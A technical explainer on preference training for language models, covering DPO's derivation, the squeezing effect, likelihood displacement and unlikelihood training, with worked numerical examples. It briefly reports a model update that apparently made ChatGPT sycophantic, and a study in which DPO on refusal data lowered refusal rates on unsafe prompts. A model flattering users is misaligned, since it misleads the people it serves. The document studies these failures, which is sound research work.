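# Learning What to Avoid Separately from What to Pursue in Preference Training

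## How preference training uses approved and rejected outputs

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about its outputs, such as which of two answers is better or which replies are acceptable. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training adds examples of what the model should avoid. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this negative feedback with the imitation of specific responses.

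Standard methods train the model on the contrast between a better and a worse output, shown together. Some researchers instead handle the two separately, by training on the bad outputs alone or by giving them their own weight, model or label. These changes are easiest to understand by comparison with the joint method, so this section explains that method first, starting with how a language model assigns probabilities.

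### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Lowering one token's probability always raises the probability of at least one other token, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit drops to 0 and the other two stay the same, the probabilities become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second token's probability more than doubles even though its logit didn't change.

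To write a response, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. This product is tiny when a response has hundreds of tokens, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69.

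Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example responses. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the example's tokens. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss and uses it to adjust every model parameter slightly so that the loss falls. Because this trains the model to imitate every example, developers can't use bad answers and have to leave them out.

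### Paired and unpaired feedback

Judgments about outputs come in two forms. In one, paired feedback, a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Lambert describes interfaces with five- or eight-point scales, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. "Approved" and "rejected" are relative terms in such data, so the rejected response may be decent and the approved one may be bad.

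Unpaired feedback labels a single output good or bad, with no matching output of the other kind. It can come from a thumbs-down button or from a verifier, a program that marks answers as passing or failing. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that such labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a model update of 25 April 2025 that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. OpenAI later thought that this change, combined with others, may have helped make the model sycophantic.

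Anyone can split a preference pair into one approved and one rejected output, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did in their experiments, but individually labeled outputs can form a pair only if the same prompt has both an approved and a rejected output.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

To learn from pairs, a developer needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends on the scores like this:

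$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2, its chance is about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 101.

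In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to produce scores that fit the labels. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Left to itself, this second stage can carry the language model towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the trained model for moving away from it:

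$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence term is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, which also helps keep the model's outputs varied.

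Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the maximisation above has an exact solution, and solved it backwards for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \left( Z(x) \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too large to compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a program can read off the two models. Maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

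$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right]$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. Lambert also reports that these methods are still widely used because they are simple, although reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better.

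The gradient of this loss shows how DPO treats the two responses:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, w \, \big[ \nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \big], \qquad w = \sigma(-m)$$

Each training step goes against the gradient, which raises the approved response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Both terms have the same weight, $\beta w$, with opposite signs. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and $w$ is one half. As the margin widens, $w$ shrinks towards zero for both responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Because both responses share the weight, a developer cannot give the rejected response more weight than the approved one, or keep pushing its probability down once the margin is wide.

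### What the joint objective leaves open

In a hypothetical example, the reference model gives the approved response to a prompt a probability of 0.10, the rejected response 0.08, and all other responses a combined 0.82. $\beta$ is set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows three models that training might produce.

| | Approved | Rejected | All other responses | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
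| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.386 | 0.223 |
| Approved rises, rejected falls | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 1.386 | 0.223 |
| Both rise | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1.386 | 0.223 |

In the row where both probabilities fall, the approved response's probability has halved and the rejected one's has fallen to an eighth of its starting value. The margin is $\log 0.5 - \log 0.125 = \log 4$, or 1.386, and $\sigma(1.386)$ is 0.8, so the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.223. The DPO loss has improved even though the model has become less likely to give the approved response. The other two rows reach the same loss, yet the rejected response has a probability of 1% in one of these models and 12% in another. That difference would matter a good deal to a developer if the rejected response were a recipe for a poison.

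Guo, Li and Chen (2025) state the general rule in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities does not change the DPO loss. The loss also does not determine which other responses receive the remaining probability, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states. In the table's second row, 94% of the probability is on responses that nobody has judged.

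It may seem odd that the approved response can fall at all when every step pulls it up. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of one small step. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $C$ for a positive constant. Then, approximately,

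$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and it tends to be large when the responses share many tokens. If it exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, training lowers the probability of the approved response along with that of the rejected one, and if it exceeds $\|g^-\|^2$, training raises both. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when training on a summarisation dataset. The rejected gradient was often the larger, and in those cases both probabilities fell.

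In one such run, reported in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, with DPO on 100 pairs from a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the approved responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far from normal practice, so the size of the drop means little for ordinary models. But Lambert notes that both probabilities often decrease under DPO and related methods, and other researchers call the fall in the approved response's probability likelihood displacement.

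The problem may lie in training on a limited set of labelled pairs rather than in comparison itself. Guo and colleagues showed that the DPO loss, taken over all possible pairs of responses, splits into two parts. The first raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its own score. The second needs no preference labels and keeps the model close to the reference model. The second part determines the individual probabilities when it is computed over all responses, provided that the loss has an optimum. Its effect is weaker on a limited set of labelled pairs, because there it also depends only on differences between responses.

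DPO is one of many joint pairwise objectives, which are losses that depend only on the difference between the model's scores for an approved and a rejected output to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score leaves these losses unchanged. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, compared 33 preference methods algebraically and found that ten of them, including DPO, optimise the same underlying objective despite their different derivations. Switching between those ten therefore does not separate the signals from approved and rejected outputs.

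### Three places to separate the signals

The most direct place is the loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, found that different preference objectives share the same update directions and differ only in the numbers that multiply them. One can write the step as

$$a \, \nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - b \, \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

DPO requires $a$ and $b$ to be equal. A developer can instead choose them independently, or give approved and rejected outputs separate terms that need no pairing, as KTO does. Setting $a$ to zero leaves a negative-only objective, a loss whose only human or checker labels are rejections. The problem in the softmax example then matters in practice, because the labels only indicate which outputs should become less likely. Something else, such as a KL term, is needed to influence which outputs replace them.

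A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and train a second model, called an anti-expert, to imitate undesirable text. When the main model generates a response, the program subtracts the anti-expert's predictions from the main model's at each token. This lowers the probability of tokens that the anti-expert predicts especially strongly. Because the subtraction happens during generation, the developer can strengthen, weaken or remove it without retraining either model.

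The last place to mark outputs as approved or rejected is the training text itself. In the simple version that Ethayarajh and colleagues describe, the developer puts a control token before each training output to mark it as desirable or undesirable, then supplies the "desirable" token when the model is in use. The model learns the good and bad text by the same next-token prediction, and no term in the loss penalizes the bad text. The model therefore avoids bad outputs only to the extent that it keeps what it learned under the "undesirable" token out of what it produces under the "desirable" one.

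All three routes raise the question of whether learning avoidance by itself generalises or protects differently from learning from pairs. Training generalises if the lesson applies to prompts and bad outputs that were not in the training data. It protects if the model still avoids the bad output when a user tries to elicit it, or after someone trains the model further. Before any experiment, there are arguments both ways. A rejection identifies one output to avoid without distinguishing good alternatives from bad ones, whereas a pair includes an example of something better. But that example may matter less than it seems if most of what the model learns from a pair comes from being pushed away from the worse output.

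An experiment in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) offers weak evidence for the latter. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with DPO on mathematical problems, using every combination of correct and incorrect answers as the approved and rejected outputs. When the rejected answer was incorrect, the model scored 57.26% with a correct approved answer and 57.09% with an incorrect one. When the rejected answer was correct, the scores were 56.72% and 56.63%. Using an incorrect rejected answer instead of a correct one therefore raised the score by about half a percentage point, while using a correct approved answer instead of an incorrect one raised it by less than a fifth of a point. These effects are small, and every run used pairs, so the experiment cannot settle how a model would perform if trained on rejected answers alone.

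## What happens when a model is pushed away from an output

Most methods that penalise rejected outputs lower the log-probability of those outputs, though they differ in how strongly they do this and when they stop. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning in reverse, and researchers call it gradient ascent because it increases the loss that fine-tuning would decrease. It changes the probabilities of outputs that nobody labelled, whether or not the method also trains the model towards an approved output.

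### How a penalty moves the logits

Consider one position in a text, where the model is about to choose the next token, and let $k$ be the rejected token. By the softmax formula, its log-probability is

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of this expression is $1 - p_k$ with respect to the rejected token's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other token $i$. Gradient ascent steps against these derivatives so that $\log p_k$ falls. With a step of size $\eta$, the logits change by

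$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

The rejected token's logit falls by one minus its probability, and every other token's logit rises by that token's own probability. So the logits of the other tokens that were already likely rise the most.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Penalising D with a step size of 1 lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises those of A, B and C by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. The table shows the probabilities after that step, after more steps penalising D, and after a single step that penalises A instead.

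| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Penalise D once | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| Penalise D three times | 0.760 | 0.182 | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Penalise D five times | 0.925 | 0.060 | 0.015 | <0.001 |
| Penalise A once | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |

After one step against D, the probabilities of B and C have also fallen, although only D was penalised. Their logits went up, but A's went up by more, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. D lost 0.036 and A gained 0.079, so more than half of A's gain came from B and C. After five steps, A has 92.5% of the probability, even though D's probability was never above 5%. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

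The push on D, which has size $1 - p_k$, also grows toward one as D becomes less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on an approved token has the same form, $1 - p$, but it shrinks to zero as the token's probability approaches one. Gradient ascent on rejected outputs has no such stopping point, so many later methods bound or gate the rejected term.

### Why unlikely outputs make it worse

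Penalising A has a much milder side effect than penalising D. In the last row of the table, B, C and D all rise. The reason is visible in the formula for a small step, which changes the log-probability of an unpenalised token $i$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta \Big( p_i + p_k - \sum_j p_j^2 \Big)$$

An unpenalised token therefore gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to one when a single token dominates and very small when the probability is spread over many tokens. In the example it is 0.365. When D is penalised, the threshold is 0.365 − 0.05 = 0.315, so A, which is above it, gains and B, which is just below it, does not. When A is penalised, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains.

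A peaked distribution raises the threshold, and so does a rejected token that was already unlikely. Language models' distributions are usually peaked, since only a few tokens in a large vocabulary make sensible continuations. Whether the rejected token was already unlikely depends on where the rejected outputs came from.

Ren and Sutherland analysed a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. They proved that the penalised class always loses probability and that the most likely of the other classes always gains. They then tested a model with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the rest. When the model favoured classes 5 to 11, penalising class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and barely changed the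 others. When they penalised class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 gained a lot and all the other classes fell, including the previously likely 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes.

This matters for preference training because developers often use rejected outputs that people or other models wrote, and the model in training may assign these off-policy outputs very low probability. Outputs that it sampled itself, called on-policy, tend to be more likely, so penalizing them should cause less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one reason why on-policy DPO often performs better. In principle, DPO's shared weight offers some protection because it shrinks once the margin between the two outputs is wide. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, argues that this weight often fails to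 suppress the gradient from "easy negatives", rejected outputs to which the model already assigns low probability.

### Measurements during DPO

A real model produces sequences, and DPO trains it toward one output and away from another at the same time. To see whether squeezing still occurs, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many responses, including the approved and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of each, answers to unrelated prompts, and random strings of words.

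Apart from a brief early rise in the approved response in some runs, every response on this list became less likely during DPO. The lost probability went to other outputs. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position along the approved response, and this sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the approved responses from −130 to −90. DPO was strengthening the model's existing first choices faster than fine-tuning strengthens the examples it trains on, and those first choices need not form a response that anyone prefers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models start to repeat phrases after DPO.

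The tracked responses also fell faster when the model had been fine-tuned for ten passes before DPO instead of one or none. This fits the threshold formula, because longer fine-tuning on approved responses makes the distribution more peaked and leaves the rejected responses less likely.

Rephrasings of rejected responses fell in probability faster than rephrasings of approved ones, although the model had trained on neither. This is some early evidence that, alongside the general decline, the training generalised to different wordings of the same content.

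If unlikely rejected outputs cause the trouble, making them more likely before penalising them should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B. They fine-tuned one copy on approved responses only, as usual, and another on both approved and rejected responses, then gave both copies the same DPO training. Before DPO, the copy trained on both kinds of response was slightly worse, winning about 47% of comparisons with the other copy. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. Its most likely outputs had also gained less probability than the other copy's.

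The size of the improvement depends on the judge, and after two passes the win rate was only 52% with Claude as judge. The comparison also leaves out degenerate responses, and the better copy was trained on twice as many responses before DPO, so reduced squeezing may not explain all of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a penalty can do less damage when the model already assigns the bad output a reasonable probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent", that is, to how developers use penalties rather than to penalties themselves.

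### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing describes where probability goes after a penalty. A related term, likelihood displacement, refers to the fall in the approved output's probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the approved one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

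They looked for it in the simplest setting, training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. After brief fine-tuning, they used DPO to train OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to prefer one answer to another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over runs. Within five steps, the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

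These reversals were brief. By the 25th step, most of OLMo-1B's probability had moved to lowercase "no" with a leading space, and Llama-3-8B had returned to "Sure". But they show that displacement can happen even with a small dataset and short responses, and that the answer that gains probability can be the opposite of the preferred one.

The explanation lies in how the model represents text. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and keeps another vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ in the vocabulary. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. With one-token answers, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, and this movement changes the logit of any token $z$ in proportion to

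$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

In an invented example, each word has a vector of two numbers, the first of which represents how negative the word is. The approved answer, "No", is (2, 1), the rejected answer, "Never", is (3, 0), and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). Moving $h$ by that amount changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. The subtraction removes most of the negativity the two answers share, and the result points away from negativity because "Never" is more negative than "No". Real models use vectors of thousands of numbers, and training also changes $W$, but Razin and colleagues found that the difference vector usually did point mostly in directions unrelated to the approved token.

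Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. For these, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^+_k,\; \sum_{k} h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of each response. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the approved response's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition of Yuan and colleagues, $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle > \|g^+\|^2$, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A developer can compute the score by running the model once over the dataset, with no training.

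The derivation sets a large number of coefficients to one, which is a fairly rough simplification, since only about 69% of them were even positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. The CHES score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public datasets by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, the approved responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits that separate two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings was a useful predictor. This suggests that overlap in wording is a poor guide to which pairs will cause displacement.

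### Training on refusals that lowered the refusal rate

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which their developers had already trained to refuse many harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more often. They used about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and held out 15% for testing. Each model generated two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals always ranked above non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model determined which ranked higher.

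One pass of DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. For over 70% of the prompts, both of the model's responses had been refusals, so in most pairs training penalised a refusal that the model represented much like the approved one. Making one refusal less likely also made other refusals less likely, and answers that complied with the request became more likely.

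The models wrote the responses in these pairs themselves, so the data was on-policy. Ren and Sutherland's analysis predicts less squeezing for such data, but sampling rejected outputs from the model is not enough to prevent this kind of failure.

Razin and colleagues proposed removing pairs whose two responses the model represents too similarly. They adjusted the CHES score for length, because the original gives high scores to pairs with long rejected responses. They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a fine-tuning term for the approved response also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals by less. As expected, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to get low scores.

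By these figures, the filtered set had only about 18 pairs out of roughly 370. Less training could by itself have limited the damage, though it would not explain why refusals increased. The benefit persisted when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs and disappeared when they kept more. Training on a separate dataset, in which human raters had labelled one refusal and one non-refusal for each prompt, also avoided displacement without any filtering. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the choice of pairs caused the failure. They don't show that CHES filtering would help in general instruction training, which Razin and colleagues left open. They note that DPO has worked well in many such settings, so displacement there may often be benign.

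Training on one prompt's responses can also affect similar responses to other prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared one gradient step on a single pair with one step on a whole batch. The single-pair step worked as intended. It made the approved response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it barely changed most other responses, although one that resembled the approved response also became more likely. After the batch step, many approved responses had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to correlations in meaning, which let an update for one response affect others.

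### Whether squeezing explains displacement

Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, for instance, describes likelihood displacement as another name for the squeezing effect. Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone can't make the approved output less likely, at least in the simplified setting in which Ren and Sutherland derived it.

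The objection is easy to check with the logit updates. At a given position, the pull toward the approved token raises that token's logit by $\eta(1 - p)$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_i$. The push away from the rejected token raises every logit except that token's by $\eta p_i$. When both act on the same distribution with equal weight, the $p_i$ terms cancel, so the approved token's logit rises by exactly $\eta$, the rejected token's falls by $\eta$, and the other logits don't change.

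Suppose that C is approved and D is rejected in the earlier example, again with a step size of 1. C rises from 0.150 to 0.333 and D falls to 0.015. A, which gained under the penalty alone, drops to 0.408. Training toward the approved token has removed the squeeze completely. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that with one prompt, one-token answers and fixed hidden embeddings, the approved answer's probability can never fall. In their account, displacement appears only when training can also change the hidden embeddings.

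Ren and Sutherland accept that the two forces cancel when they act in the same context, but reply that the contexts usually differ. Two long responses to a prompt share a context only until their first different token. After that, the model predicts each response's next token from a different text, so the pull toward the approved response and the push away from the rejected one act in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave a full analysis of how the two forces interact to later work.

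The two accounts seem more complementary than opposed. A penalty in the rejected response's context can make the approved response less likely only if the update carries over to the approved response's context. In Ren and Sutherland's equations, the size of this effect depends on how similarly the model treats the two contexts. They found that the model's first choices gained probability along the approved response, so some of the effect does carry over. But their measurements don't separate squeezing from the changes in hidden embeddings that Razin and colleagues describe. Similarity is the better-supported explanation of why approved responses become less likely, because CHES predicted in advance which pairs would cause this.

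The dispute matters less for a negative-only objective because the objective doesn't raise the probability of an approved output, which could otherwise cancel the squeeze. Unless another term in the loss holds the distribution in place, the penalty has the same effect as in the first rows of the table.

### Where the freed probability goes

In the four-token example, the loss on D depends only on D's probability. A model that gives D a probability of 0.014 gets the same loss whether the remaining probability goes mostly to A, mostly to C, or equally to A, B and C. The split in the table came from the softmax and the model's probabilities before training.

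Adding approved outputs, like DPO's margin, narrows where the probability can go but does not fully determine it. Kim and colleagues proved that even a model that minimises the DPO loss can distribute the probability left for unlabelled responses in any way.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the model was already likely to produce. If a model usually answers a medical question correctly but occasionally gives a dangerous answer, penalising the dangerous answer is likely to strengthen the correct one. If the model's usual answer is a different mistake, the same penalty is likely to strengthen that mistake. The rejection label does not show which case applies.

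## Unlikelihood training

Researchers were penalising unwanted text several years before DPO. The first widely used method was unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). Its original purpose was to stop language models from repeating themselves, which had nothing to do with human approval.

### Repetition and common words

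Language models of the time often got stuck in loops, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. One model, given the start of a passage about a song with lyrics in several languages, listed a few languages and then repeated "Portuguese" until it ran out of space. Welleck and colleagues measured the problem with a 16-layer model trained on over 100 million words of Wikipedia. In its greedy continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model also overused common words. Its top predictions on a held-out set included about 11,600 different words, while the real text had 18,900.

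GPT-2, a much larger model of the same period, had the same fault, so more data did not seem to help. Welleck and colleagues blamed the ordinary training objective, which raises the probability of the correct next token but does not single out any wrong token.

### The loss and its negative candidates

Unlikelihood training adds a list of such tokens. At each position $t$, the developer chooses a set $\mathcal{C}^t$ of negative candidates, which are tokens that should not come next, and the loss is

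$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}^t = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

This is zero when every candidate has zero probability, and it grows without limit as a candidate's probability approaches one. The token-level version adds it to the ordinary loss, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

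For repetition, the candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. If the text so far is "the cat watched the dog and the", and the next word is "bird", then the candidates are "the", "cat", "watched", "dog" and "and". Nobody has to label them. The list also includes common words, because they have usually appeared already.

But human text rarely contains loops, so this version seldom trains the model on the situations where it gets stuck. The sequence-level version uses the model's own output. Given 50 tokens of a human-written passage, the model greedily generates 100 more. A program then looks for repeated n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) and makes each token in a repeat the negative candidate at its position. These updates only penalize tokens, since the correct continuation is unknown. Welleck and colleagues therefore mixed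 them about equally with the model's earlier training on human text, for 1,500 updates in all.

### How hard the loss pushes

Let $p$ be the probability of a penalised token $c$, and $p_i$ that of any other token. The softmax gives $\partial p / \partial z_c = p(1-p)$ and $\partial p / \partial z_i = -p\,p_i$. Differentiating $-\log(1-p)$ divides both by $1-p$, so a training step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

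$$\Delta z_c = -\eta\, p, \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, \frac{p}{1-p}\, p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the penalised logit by $\eta(1-p)$ instead. The table compares the two for a step size of 1.

| Probability of the penalised token | Change in its logit, gradient ascent | Change in its logit, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

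Unlikelihood training penalizes unwanted tokens most strongly when the model assigns them high probability. This suits repetition, where the unwanted token is often the most probable one.

Unlikelihood still sends the freed probability to the same places as gradient ascent, because every logit change in its update is the gradient-ascent change multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. When the steps are small and only one token is penalised, both methods follow the same path, but unlikelihood slows down as $p$ falls. In the earlier four-token example, five steps of gradient ascent against D, which started at 5%, took A from 50% to 92.5%. Five steps of unlikelihood take A to only 52.1%, but they leave D at 3.7%. The squeezing is therefore milder mainly because the loss has little effect on tokens that are already unlikely.

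The token-level version has a further safeguard, because its ordinary loss term raises the probability of the correct next token at the same position. Probability removed from the unwanted tokens can therefore shift to the correct one.

### Results on repetition

Welleck and colleagues compared four versions of their Wikipedia model. They used both greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and searches for the most likely one overall. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

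| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The sequence-level version produced most of the reduction in repetition without raising perplexity. On GPT-2, repeats fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, but perplexity was higher, at 18.49 compared with 15.82 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text.

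The penalty may not have to target repeats. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model generated, greedy repetition on the validation set still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. Targeting repeats brought it down to 13.0%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the model's most probable choices less likely in general. But penalising 90% of the tokens did not reduce greedy repetition, and it halved the number of different words the model used.

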